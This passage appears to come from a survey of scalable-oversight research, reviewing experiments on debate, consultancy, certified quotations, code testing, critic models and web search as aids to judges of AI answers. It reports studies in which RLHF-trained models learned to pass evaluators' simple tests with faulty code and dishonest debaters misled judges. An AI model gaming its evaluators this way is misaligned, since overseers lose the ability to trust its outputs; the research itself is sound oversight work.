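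To study the effects of persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues built twenty debaters of different strengths from four language models and had them compete. They rated each debater on the Elo scale, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often each player wins. A debater with rating *E*₁ should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)) of its debates against one with rating *E*₂, so a debater with a 200-point lead should win about 76% of the time. The ratings depend only on whom the judge believes, so experimenters can calculate them without knowing the correct answers.

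More persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. Every model was more convincing when it defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for higher-rated models. In consultancy, however, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' training had already made them good at defending correct answers, so selection mostly improved their defence of wrong ones. In debate, an opponent who improves at the same rate can expose the more convincing lies, which a judge alone with a consultant can't do.

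The judges in these tournaments were language models, and there is less evidence from human judges. Khan and colleagues tested human judges with two weaker arguers, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, with ratings 62 and 201 points below the arguer in the main experiment. Both were less persuasive as consultants, and judges of their debates were less accurate, which fits the trend. But the two gave similar results despite the large gap between their ratings, so people and models probably differ in what persuades them. The questions also differed from those in the main experiment.

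Some of the improvement among stronger debaters probably came from better quotations. The stronger debaters used more and longer verified passages, while weaker debaters more often quoted text that did not exist. Poor quotation was also the main reason debates misled human judges. In 67% of the debates they judged wrongly, the debater defending the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly, often missing a passage that proved its case or disproved the opponent's. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

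All these results come from models released by early 2024, and today's models are far more capable. If the trends continue, stronger arguers should make debate more reliable and consultancy less reliable, but neither experiment shows that the trends will continue. Khan and colleagues also warn that their models had been trained to be honest and often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. A model that consistently tries to deceive might behave differently.

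### Taking the quotations away

Khan and colleagues report a test in their appendix that bears directly on the value of the tool. They ran three versions of debates and consultancies, in which arguers could use only quotations, only arguments in their own words, or both. GPT-4-Turbo served as both arguer and judge.

Judges were least accurate in both protocols when arguers had no quotations, because an arguer with the wrong answer could lie more easily. They were most accurate with quotations alone, because adding arguments let the dishonest side make misleading evidence look relevant. Khan and colleagues still used quotations and arguments together in their main experiments, because people find a bare list of quotations hard to follow and AI systems normally explain their answers.

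The test shows that quotations help, but it does not isolate the effect of certification. That would require a fourth version in which arguers could quote freely and no software checked the quotations. The result also comes from a model judge, and Khan and colleagues found that their model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite instructions to ignore them.

Khan and colleagues surveyed their human judges, and 81% of the sixteen who replied said they mostly relied on quotations to reach a decision.

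### Why two earlier experiments found no benefit

Parrish and colleagues had tested debate on QuALITY questions before either of these studies, and twice found that it did not help. In the first experiment (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, 2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired fourteen professional writers to defend assigned answers. Each writer could write up to 500 characters and attach up to three passages from the story. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the full story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the passages both sides had chosen, and some saw the story, the passages and the arguments.

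Showing judges the passages made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. About half of the questions had wrong answers that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On those questions, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the passages and 71.7% with the passages and arguments.

Judges also favored answers supported by more text. For every ten extra words in an argument, the share of judges who chose its answer rose by about 1.2 percentage points, although arguments for correct answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones. Each extra passage raised that share by 4.2 points if judges also saw the arguments, and by 2.8 if they saw only the passages. An arguer with a weak case could exploit this by adding accurate quotations that prove little.

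Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the writers could not answer each other. In the second experiment, they hired ten writers to rebut the existing arguments and gave judges up to five minutes with the story per judgment. They kept the 16 most accurate of 32 candidates as judges. With passages alone, these judges were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.1%, and otherwise abstained. With arguments, they were right 72.8% of the time and wrong 20.4%. Adding rebuttals hardly changed these rates (72.2% and 20.7%). The differences could be due to chance, but judges who read arguments were more often confident in a wrong answer.

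That pattern faded when Parrish and colleagues changed the payments so that judges gained by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. Judges who had read both rounds of arguments were then wrong 13.3% of the time, almost as often as those who had seen only passages (13.7%). But judges with arguments also gave fewer correct answers, because they now abstained on 22% of questions after the rebuttals.

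These results seem to contradict the ten-point advantages that Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues found. But the experiments compared different things.

| Experiment | What judges could read of the story | Comparison group | Accuracy in comparison group | Accuracy in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | All of it, for 90 seconds | Passages from both sides, no arguments | 73.3% (about half the questions) | 71.7% |
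| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | All of it, for 5 minutes | Passages from both sides, no arguments | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | Quotations only | One consultant with quotations | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations only | One consultant with quotations | 78% | 88% |

Differences between the comparison groups explain much of the disagreement. In the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, judges in the comparison groups already had evidence from both sides, so the results show that written arguments added nothing to opposing quotations. The appendix test by Khan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In the two later studies, the comparison group heard only one side, so those studies measured the effect of adding an opponent, which Parrish and colleagues never tested.

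Access to the story probably mattered as well. Judges had 90 seconds to skim it and could find some answers on their own, so they needed the arguments less. They could also click on a passage to see it in the story and read the surrounding text. This addressed the main weakness of a certified quotation, its missing context, because judges could use the quotation to find the relevant page and didn't have to trust the arguer's selection.

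Michael and colleagues offer another explanation. Their debaters never knew which round would be the last, so a debater who lied might have to defend the lie against another reply. Debates fixed at one or two rounds put less pressure on a dishonest debater. Experiments with model judges give this explanation little support. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that judges were equally accurate after one and two turns, and the model judges of Khan and colleagues did best after one or two rounds. Neither experiment tested debates whose length the debaters did not know.

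The questions may have contributed too. Parrish and colleagues noticed that some of their questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and that both answers to these were partly defensible. Khan and colleagues used only questions on which all careful readers had agreed. So did Michael and colleagues, who also let judges question the arguers. None of these four experiments varied one of these features while holding the others fixed, so their separate effects remain unknown.

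### Accurate quotations from an unreliable source

Quotations are more useful when the source is fiction. The story determines what is true in it, so a judge who understands the text correctly will reach the right answer. A newspaper article or a scientific paper can be wrong, and certifying a quotation does not detect errors in the source.

GopherCite, a language model that Menick and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2022, answers factual questions and supports each answer with a verbatim quotation from a document. Menick and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and found that an answer could be well supported by the quoted text and still be false.

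A judge who works with real documents must decide whether a quoted passage is genuine, whether it supports the answer, and whether its author is right. Matching software can check only the first of these. An opponent can help with the other two by quoting the rest of the page or a better source, if one exists and the debate's rules allow it.

### What the opponent adds to the quotations

Consultants and debaters had the same quotation tool in the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, so the tool cannot explain why debate did better. The difference was that debate gave someone a reason to quote the evidence against each answer.

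An opponent both argues for the other answer and replies to the first arguer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* separates these two contributions with a protocol called double consultancy, in which a model judge reads one consultant's argument for each answer but the consultants do not respond to each other.

| Protocol | Judge accuracy, easier questions | Judge accuracy, harder questions |
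|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two consultants who do not respond to each other | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Hearing both sides accounts for almost all of the gain on the easier questions. On the harder ones, it accounts for 5.3 of the 9.0 points, and the exchange between the debaters accounts for the other 3.7. This fits Parrish and colleagues' finding that quotations from both sides helped human judges even though nobody explained or rebutted anything.

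Requiring quotations in favour of each answer is therefore an easy first step in designing an oversight procedure. Its value is limited by how well the honest side searches the source, and the error analyses show how often that search fails. A longer quotation limit would not have helped a debater who never noticed the decisive passage, and it would help little if no such passage existed. In 26% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, quotations could not easily demonstrate the correct answer, and in 14% the judge would have had to infer much that the story left unsaid.

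## Running code and tests

Running code seems a much stronger tool for a judge than certified quotations, though judges who use it can still miss faults. Quotations show only the passages the arguer chose, while a judge can run the arguer's program on any input and see a result the arguer can't hide. In one experiment, however, student programmers who could write and run their own tests still accepted almost half of the faulty programs that a trained model produced.

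### What a test proves

Running a program shows what it did on one input. To use the run as a test, somebody must also know what the program should have done. Suppose a function is meant to find the smallest non-negative integer missing from a sorted list, and it returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 4, 6. A judge will notice the error only if they realise that the right answer is 0.

If the expected result is right, a failed test proves that the program is wrong, but a passed test proves only that the program is right on that input. Let *q* be the fraction of all inputs on which a faulty program fails. If a judge tests *n* inputs chosen at random, the probability of missing the fault is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. When *q* is 5%, this probability is about 60% with ten tests, and the judge would need 59 tests to bring it below 5%. When *q* is 1%, the judge would need 299 tests.

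Even these figures are optimistic, because people don't choose their tests at random. They try short lists and small numbers because they can work out the right answers in their heads. If a fault appears only on large or unusual inputs, *q* is zero among the inputs they try, and no number of such tests will find it.

Testing also changes which faults remain. In a hypothetical example, a judge receives 100 correct programs and 100 faulty ones. Eighty of the faulty programs fail on half of all simple inputs, and the other twenty fail only on unusual ones. Three simple tests catch seventy of the eighty and none of the twenty. Of the 130 programs that pass, 100 (77%) are correct, and 20 of the 30 faulty ones have a fault that simple tests cannot find. Seven more simple tests would raise the share of passing programs that are correct only to 83%.

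Suppose a developer then trains the model to pass simple tests, and this reverses the mixture, so that twenty faulty programs fail on simple inputs and eighty fail only on unusual ones. A program that passes three tests is now correct only 55% of the time. A judge who learned from the earlier programs to be 77% sure would be overconfident, even though every test result is still accurate.

### Training a model to pass simple tests

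In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder for people to detect. They compared people's verdicts on outputs from the same model before and after training, using programming problems in one arm of the study and reading questions in the other.

The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic tasks with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they built a substitute. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as large numbers. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model, Deepseek-Coder-7B, whenever its program passed the problem's two simplest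 tests, defined as those the model's early attempts had passed most often. This reward predicted evaluators' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as one evaluator's verdicts predicted another's (0.63), and better than true correctness did (0.49).

Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, then judged programs from both versions of the model on a sample of 250 problems. They had ten minutes per program, could run it and write their own tests, and did not know which version had written it. A verdict given with full confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong.

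In the reading experiment, Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question from QuALITY and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Unlike the judges in the quotation experiments, they could check any claim against the full passage, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), far more than most people can read in three minutes. Wen and colleagues trained the model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated human verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected on similar arguments, and the other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models.

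| Task and source of the reward | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, two simplest tests | 68.7% | 54.3% | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 57.1% | 41.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 59.2% | 51.8% | 46.7% | 70.2% |

Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs and 6.0 or 9.4 points more of the reading answers. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rates only from questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so differences in which questions each version failed cannot explain the increase.

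Evaluators were no less careful with programs from the trained model. They spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. Nine of the ten still made more errors, although with so few people the average increase was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049). After the model was trained, they more often rated its wrong programs as correct with 75% confidence, whereas the readers more often rated its wrong answers as correct with full confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest that the programmers knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of faults.

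### How the faulty programs changed

Faulty programs from the original model usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, faulty programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, even though the model had never seen those tests. In one case, a program passed four tests and the evaluator was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests for that problem. It would pass four tests drawn at random from that APPS set about 0.5% of the time. Wen and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often such large gaps occur.

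The code also became harder to read. Faulty programs from the trained model had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more tangled branches and loops. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests, which the trained model was good at passing.

The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that experienced readers look for first. In one problem, a cinema clerk starts with no change and sells 25-rouble tickets to people holding notes of 25, 50 or 100 roubles. The original model's program looked back at earlier customers without checking that there were any, and an evaluator soon spotted this. The trained model's program was also wrong but had no mistake that obvious. The evaluator accepted it after running five tests, which all passed.

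### What the experiment says about tests as a defence

Everyone in the programming arm could run the code, so the study did not measure how much worse they would have done without that tool. They accepted fewer wrong outputs than the readers, both before and after the model was trained, but the two arms differed in their tasks, participants and time limits. Even though the programmers could run the code, their false positives rose by 18 points once the model had learned to pass the kind of test that people write.

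A further experiment suggests that the reward caused most of this. Wen and colleagues trained another version of the model and rewarded it only for passing every APPS test. This version wrote more correct programs, the false-positive rate rose much less than under the simpler reward, and evaluators' confidence matched their accuracy better. This gives developers a reason to train on tests that go well beyond those a human judge would try.

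Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that flaws in the original study's training setup exaggerated its results. In the reading task, the reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward an answer only for sounding right. The model that wrote the arguments saw a passage cut so short that GPT-4o judged 86–88% of the questions unanswerable from it. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and switched to Llama 3.1, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they restored the cuts but kept Llama 3.1, accuracy still did not fall as the reward rose, so the fall in the original study may also have depended on the choice of model.

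The programming experiment had a milder form of the same problem. The training software truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues say this limit may have taught the model to write dense code, which could explain part of the loss in readability. They did not repeat the programming experiment, and they used no human judges in the one they did repeat. Wen and colleagues replied that many developers truncate long texts to save computing power, and that real supervisors often lack time to check a long source. Their reply was published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique.

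The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. It has less bearing on whether tests protect a judge, because people did judge these programs and their tests missed the faults. The models and the time limit matter more for that question. Both models had only about seven billion parameters, and Wen and colleagues did not test whether more time or more skilled evaluators would have changed the outcome.

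### Letting software choose the test

The evaluators in that study had to think of their own tests. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system that generates tests for the user. A language model writes several candidate programs for a request and a set of possible tests. The software runs every test on every candidate and looks for a test on which the candidates give different results. It then asks the user whether the expected result in that test is right, and discards the candidates that contradict the answer.

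In an example from *Intent Formalization* (2026), a user asks for a function that finds the elements two lists share. The request does not specify whether a repeated element should appear once or several times, and the candidate functions differ on this. The user settles the question by rejecting a test that expects duplicates, without reading any code.

TiCoder prefers tests that split the candidates evenly. It scores each test by dividing the size of the smaller group by that of the larger, so a test that half the candidates pass scores 1 and a test that all of them pass scores 0. An even split removes about half the candidates whichever way the user answers. A test that every candidate passes wouldn't help the user choose between them, though it could still reveal something about the program.

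Fakhoury and colleagues tested the method with fifteen programmers, ten of them PhD students and five from industry. Each task offered five short programs, four faulty ones by GPT-3.5 and one correct reference solution, and participants had up to fifteen minutes to find the correct one. Every participant did one task with each of three assistants. The first only showed the five programs. The second began by presenting two tests and asking whether each should pass or fail. The third showed the inputs of the same tests but required participants to supply the expected outputs. Participants could copy and run the programs with all three assistants.

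| Assistant | Average correctness | Average time | Mental demand (0–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows all five programs | 0.40 | 328 seconds | 12.5 |
| Asks whether tests should pass | 0.84 | 284 seconds | 7.5 |
| Asks for the expected outputs | 0.64 | 254 seconds | 7.6 |

Only the second assistant's improvement in correctness was statistically significant (*p* = 0.001), and the differences in time could be due to chance. Having fewer programs to choose from cannot explain the whole gain. After a person answered two tests correctly, three or four of the five programs remained, so guessing would have been right 25–33% of the time instead of 20%.

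Participants who had only the list of programs could also write tests, but some tested badly or not at all. On one task, three of them each chose a different wrong program. One had run nothing, and the other two had written tests that missed the faults. On another task, two participants tested only the programs that had looked right at first.

The experimenters made the setting favourable to TiCoder by selecting tests that would eliminate one or two of the faulty programs, and the assistant wasn't trying to deceive anyone. A dishonest arguer who controlled both the programs and the tests could offer only tests that its faulty program passed. The method also needs several candidate programs with different faults, because no test will separate them if they all make the same mistake.

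Users can also be wrong. When participants saw a test stating that the smallest number missing from 1, 2, 4, 6 was 0, all of them accepted it. When they had to supply the answer themselves, half wrote 3, which eliminated the correct program from their choices. Fakhoury and colleagues suspect that people might also have accepted the test if the assistant had proposed 3. They recommend letting users skip a test when they are unsure.

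One experiment used MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and a simulated user who never makes such mistakes. One answer from this user raised the share of problems on which GPT-4's first suggestion was correct from 67% to 82%. Four more answers added only two percentage points. Fakhoury and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what real users could gain.

### Showing what happens inside the program

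A judge can also learn more from each run. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested an editor that displays the values of a program's variables beside each line and updates them whenever the code changes. Of the seventeen participants, mostly students, eight used this editor and nine used an ordinary one, in which they could run the code and add commands to print any value.

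Both groups had ten minutes for each of two tasks, and each task came with five AI-written suggestions. One task was to find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a text, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. None of its five suggestions was fully correct. The other task was to calculate statistics from a table of data about dogs, and two of its suggestions were correct.

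All six failures to judge the suggestions properly occurred in the group without the live display. In the letter-pair task, three people accepted a faulty program, and in the other task, three ran out of time before they finished checking. With such small groups, the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.206 for each task), so the study is only weak evidence for the tool.

The three participants who gave false positives could have found the fault by running the program on the text that the experimenters supplied, which contained a tie. One never ran the program. The other two ran a single suggestion, saw a plausible pair of letters and did not notice that another pair was equally common. One of these two also trusted a code comment stating that the program resolved ties alphabetically. Comments do not affect what a program does, so this participant was relying on the arguer's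 word for what they needed to check.

Five of the eight people with the live display found the fault because they saw the count for each pair and noticed that two were tied, which the final output alone did not show. In the data table task, people with the display spent 14% of their time reading the suggestions, compared with 30% in the other group, and reported less mental effort. In the letter-pair task they did not report less effort, perhaps because everyone in that group went on to debug the program after finding the fault.

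### Critics that point to a fault

None of these tools shows the judge where a program is likely to fail. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to do this. It quotes parts of a program and comments on what is wrong with each. Contractors created its training examples by hiding faults in programs written by ChatGPT and describing each one. They aimed for faults that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts.

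In one example, a program had to refuse access to any file outside a folder called "/safedir", but it checked only whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT pointed to the line with this check and warned that someone could get around it with a similarly named folder. A judge can then run the program on a file in "/safedir_old", a test few people would have thought to try.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the hidden faults than human contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and spent about fifty minutes on each program, five times the limit that Wen and colleagues set. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower score mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular software libraries and the difficulty of the faults. They add that better reviewers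 surely exist.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent faults much more often than people did. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent faults than CriticGPT did. They often deleted its comments but seldom added their own, so their reviews mostly discussed the parts of the program that CriticGPT had commented on. The study measured the quality of these reviews. Contractors did not have to accept or reject whole programs, so the results don't show how much CriticGPT would have reduced false positives.

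A judge can expose an invented fault by asking the critic for an input on which the program fails, then trying it. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied debates in which critics often gave this kind of concrete objection. A strong language model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its answer, while a second copy of the model decided independently whether the answer was right and argued for its view. The judge, always a weaker language model, then gave a verdict. For comparison, judges also heard the first model defend its answer without a critic, a setup called open consultancy.

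The critic helped in both pairs of models that worked on logic puzzles, but in only one of the three pairs that worked on code. In those three successful pairs, it raised the judges' macro-F1 by 14 to 16 percentage points, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Macro-F1 is a score that gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right and wrong answers. In the other two code pairs, it changed by −0.2 and +1.4 points.

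One debate shows how a single input can prove a program wrong. The program had to build a tree, a branching structure of *n* connected points, whose sizes added up to a given total *s*. A point's size is the number of points in the branch that starts there, including itself. The program rejected a request only if *s* was less than *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the supplied examples, made a table of successful checks and accepted the program. After a critic explained the correct minimum and gave an input on which the program failed, the judge considered three points with a total of 3, saw that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

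In another debate, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was 0. The judge included this case in a table of checks but claimed that the code handled 0 separately. The code did not, and would have printed 4. The judge accepted the program with high confidence. It had traced the code in its written reasoning, where it could make up a result. Running the program on 0 would have shown the 4.

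Naming the right input therefore makes a check decisive only if the judge carries it out. In the code pair that improved, judges had checked the answer themselves in 99% of correct verdicts without a critic and 98% with one. In the two pairs that did not improve, this share fell from 82% to 31% and from 67% to 53% when a critic took part. These judges tended to summarise the critic's claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise attributes most errors on code to judges who took shortcuts.

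The critics in the unsuccessful pairs were also hardly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and longer debates did not make up for this. In the pairs that improved, judges who read only the critic's first message reached the same verdict as those who read the full debate in 94–99% of cases. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues claim only that their explanation fits their results. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison with human judges who can run the named input.

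### When the tests themselves are wrong

Judges often rely on tests that somebody else wrote, and these can be faulty. In 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two collections of software problems that researchers use to score AI systems, and found many faulty tests.

A test can be too weak, so that wrong programs pass, or it can demand the wrong result, so that correct programs fail. The second flaw removes the main advantage of testing, which is that a failure proves the program wrong. Suppose half of all programs are correct and a set of tests lets through 10% of the wrong ones. If every correct program passes, a program that fails is certainly wrong. If the tests also reject 20% of the correct programs, then 20 of every 100 correct programs and 90 of every 100 wrong ones fail, so a program that fails has about an 18% chance of being correct.

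AI-written tests have the same weakness. In one task used by Fakhoury and colleagues, both tests the assistant proposed had the wrong expected result. One required the function to accept "Hello_world", although the task allowed only lowercase letters. Everyone asked to approve or reject these tests spotted the mistakes, but the rule was simple and the tests were short. A judge who could not solve a problem alone might not know which result to expect.

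Faulty tests can also distort the experiments. Wen and colleagues treated a program as correct if it passed every APPS test. If those were 34 random tests, a program that failed on 5% of inputs would pass them all about 17% of the time. The APPS tests are designed to cover difficult cases, so the true rate may well be lower. But Wen and colleagues would have scored an evaluator as wrong for finding a fault that the tests missed.

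## Web search by the judge

A web search lets the judge look beyond the quotations the arguer chose, because the judge writes the query and the arguer usually has no control over the sources. But nobody guarantees that the results are accurate. The pages may be wrong or out of date, describe a different case, or merely repeat the disputed claim.

### From claim to verdict

Recchia and colleagues published a log of one person's search, made from a screen recording. The person had to choose the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry," which differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*. The person searched Google for "lojban klaku krixa" and opened an entry in a Lojban dictionary, which defines *krixa* as crying out, yelling or howling. Since mourners usually weep, this favours the sentence with *klaku*.

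A judge first has to decide which claim to look up. In one example, an AI system claimed that both sentences began with "At the funeral, I", that *klaku* meant crying, and that *krixa* meant screaming. Confirming the first claim would not have helped, because it holds for both sentences.

The judge then has to turn the claim into a query. Searching for both words together gives neither answer an advantage, whereas a judge who searches for "klaku means cry" is looking for support for one of them. Many people search for the claim itself. Scientific American's *How Search Engines Boost Misinformation* reports that a 2021 guide from the US Surgeon General's office told readers who doubted a health claim to type it into a search engine. A judge who does this uses the arguer's words, so the arguer influences which pages appear.

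Search results depend on who has written about the topic. The constructed language Lojban has public dictionaries, but a new rumour may appear only on the sites that are spreading it. Researchers call a topic or phrase a data void when a search engine finds little reliable information about it and fills the results with poor sources.

Finally, the judge has to draw a conclusion from the results, and may be tempted to stop at the first page that agrees with the answer, even if that page supports only one step of the reasoning. The judge may also mistake a search that found no objection for confirmation.

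### Twenty minutes of research per question

The Lojban question comes from the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had already done a small version of the task conscientiously, and gave each of them 48 two-choice questions over several weeks, twelve each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. The researchers reworded the legal and surgical questions until Google no longer returned the originals, and experts checked that each still had a clear answer.

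Participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that the model was usually but not always right, and gave a second probability. They gave a third after about twenty minutes of online research, during which they could not use AI chatbots. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

About half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, each marked with a priority. For the funeral sentence, the two questions marked most important were about the exact meanings of *klaku* and *krixa*.

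Participants who had only GPT-4's answer were right 74% of the time, and those who also had the research questions were right 73% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.19). Each participant spent roughly sixteen hours on research, but neither group was more accurate than someone who accepted all of GPT-4's answers, who would have scored 75%.

The research did make participants more confident. Among those without the research questions, it multiplied the odds they gave to the correct answer by about 2.2 on average. This increase alone doesn't show that they learned anything, because GPT-4 was right on three questions in four, and a judge who learned nothing could achieve the same average by multiplying the odds on GPT-4's answer by 4.7 every time. When GPT-4 was wrong, participants were also more confident in its answer after their research than before, even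 those who earned a bonus for each correct answer.

Participants did learn something, since those in the group without research questions raised the odds on GPT-4's answer by a factor about half as large when the answer was wrong as when it was right. But this was not enough to make them reject many of the wrong answers.

Participants' explanations show how this happened. Many became more confident because they had found nothing that contradicted the AI. One person who accepted a wrong answer wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another followed the research questions one by one and took each match with the AI's reasoning as a sign that the final answer was right.

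Finding no contradiction is some evidence for an answer, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to find one if the answer were wrong. Suppose twenty minutes of research would turn up a contradiction for 30% of GPT-4's wrong answers and an apparent contradiction for 5% of its right ones. A judge who starts out 75% confident in an answer and finds no contradiction should become only about 80% confident.

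The research questions were often unhelpful. Recchia and colleagues asked experts to review the questions for the twelve problems that GPT-4 had got wrong. On average, the experts thought that only 39% of the questions would lead a non-expert towards the correct answer, rising to 55% for those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. For the three Lojban problems, they approved four of the eighteen questions. The arguer had in effect chosen what the judge should check, and a model that misinterprets a problem may fail to identify which of its own claims are doubtful.

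Participants with these questions moved towards GPT-4's wrong answers as much as the others did, but moved less towards its right ones. The guidance therefore made them more cautious only when GPT-4 was right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the extra reading may also have split people's attention, and that the topics were too specialised for a beginner to master in twenty minutes.

The results differed between the two waves of participants. In the first wave of 67 people, those with research questions were right 72% of the time and the others 74%, a gap of about one question in 48 (*p* = 0.027). In the second wave of 39 people, the figures were 75% and 74% (*p* = 0.54). Between the waves, the researchers added a $15 bonus for each correct answer and let people research for longer, though few did. They also stopped telling people who reached a conclusion early to spend the remaining time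 checking the AI's other claims. Any of these changes might have removed the disadvantage, but the difference between the waves might also be due to chance, since the second wave was small.

### Searching without the AI's answer

Ten more people answered the same 48 questions using only web search, and answered 73% correctly on average. Taken at face value, this means showing people an AI answer that was right 75% of the time hardly improved their accuracy. But with so few people, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 82%. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this group in advance and did not assign people to it at random.

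The range of scores is more informative than the average. The two best searchers scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while the two worst scored 50% and 58%, lower than 98% of them. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 12 percentage points among the searchers and 4 among people who saw GPT-4's answers without the research questions.

If each person had an independent 74% chance on every question, luck alone would give a standard deviation of about 6 points, more than the 4 observed. Scores bunch together like this when people get the same questions right, either because everyone finds them easy or because everyone accepts the same AI answers. Since GPT-4's own score was 75%, deference to its answers probably explains much of the bunching. Those answers may have helped weak searchers and held back strong ones, though ten people are too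 few to establish this.

Recchia and colleagues do not systematically describe what the best searchers did differently. They tried to teach the method to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, by fine-tuning it on 72 records of the two best searchers' research. The model then wrote imitation research records for 362 other questions, but it was no more accurate than when it answered directly. The funeral search is their published example of a searcher's record. That searcher compared both words in one query and, rather than stopping at the first agreement, continued for about 220 more recorded steps after reaching the dictionary.

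If judges search before they see the AI's answer, their agreement with the AI becomes more informative. For example, if a judge is right 73% of the time from searching alone, an AI is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, they would agree on about 62% of questions, and their shared answer would be right 89% of the time. On the remaining questions, the AI would be right only 53% of the time. A judge who sided with the AI in every disagreement would still score 75% overall, but would know which answers to doubt. In practice, some questions are hard for both, so agreement would be less reliable than in this example.

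### Searching to check the news

The freelancers were researching subjects covered by textbooks and dictionaries. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) studied a harder setting, in which people used search engines to judge recent news articles. The study involved no AI system, and the articles took the place of AI arguments.

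The researchers selected the most popular articles of the day from mainstream and low-quality news sites. Professional fact-checkers rated each one independently, and their most common verdict served as the correct answer. American participants then decided whether the article's central claim was true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. In two of the five experiments, the researchers told one group, but not the other, to search for evidence from another source. In the other three, the same people judged an article before and after searching.

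Searching raised belief in false articles in all five experiments. In the first, the share of false articles that people rated as true rose by 5.7 percentage points, from about 30% to 36%. But searching also tended to raise belief in true articles, so its overall value depends on what share of the articles people check are true. The last column below applies the break-even formula from the hypothetical example in the first section, counting an article as accepted only if the participant rated it true.

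| Experiment | Rise in belief, false articles | Rise in belief, true articles | Search helps overall if the share of true articles exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, new articles | 5.7 points | 7.2 points | 44% |
| Before and after, new articles | 7.1 points | 2.1 points | 77% |
| Before and after, same articles months later | 6.6 points | 4.7 points | 58% |
| Before and after, COVID-19 articles | 6.7 points | 3.0 points | 69% |
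| Separate groups, recorded Google searches | 10.7 points | 15 points | 42% |

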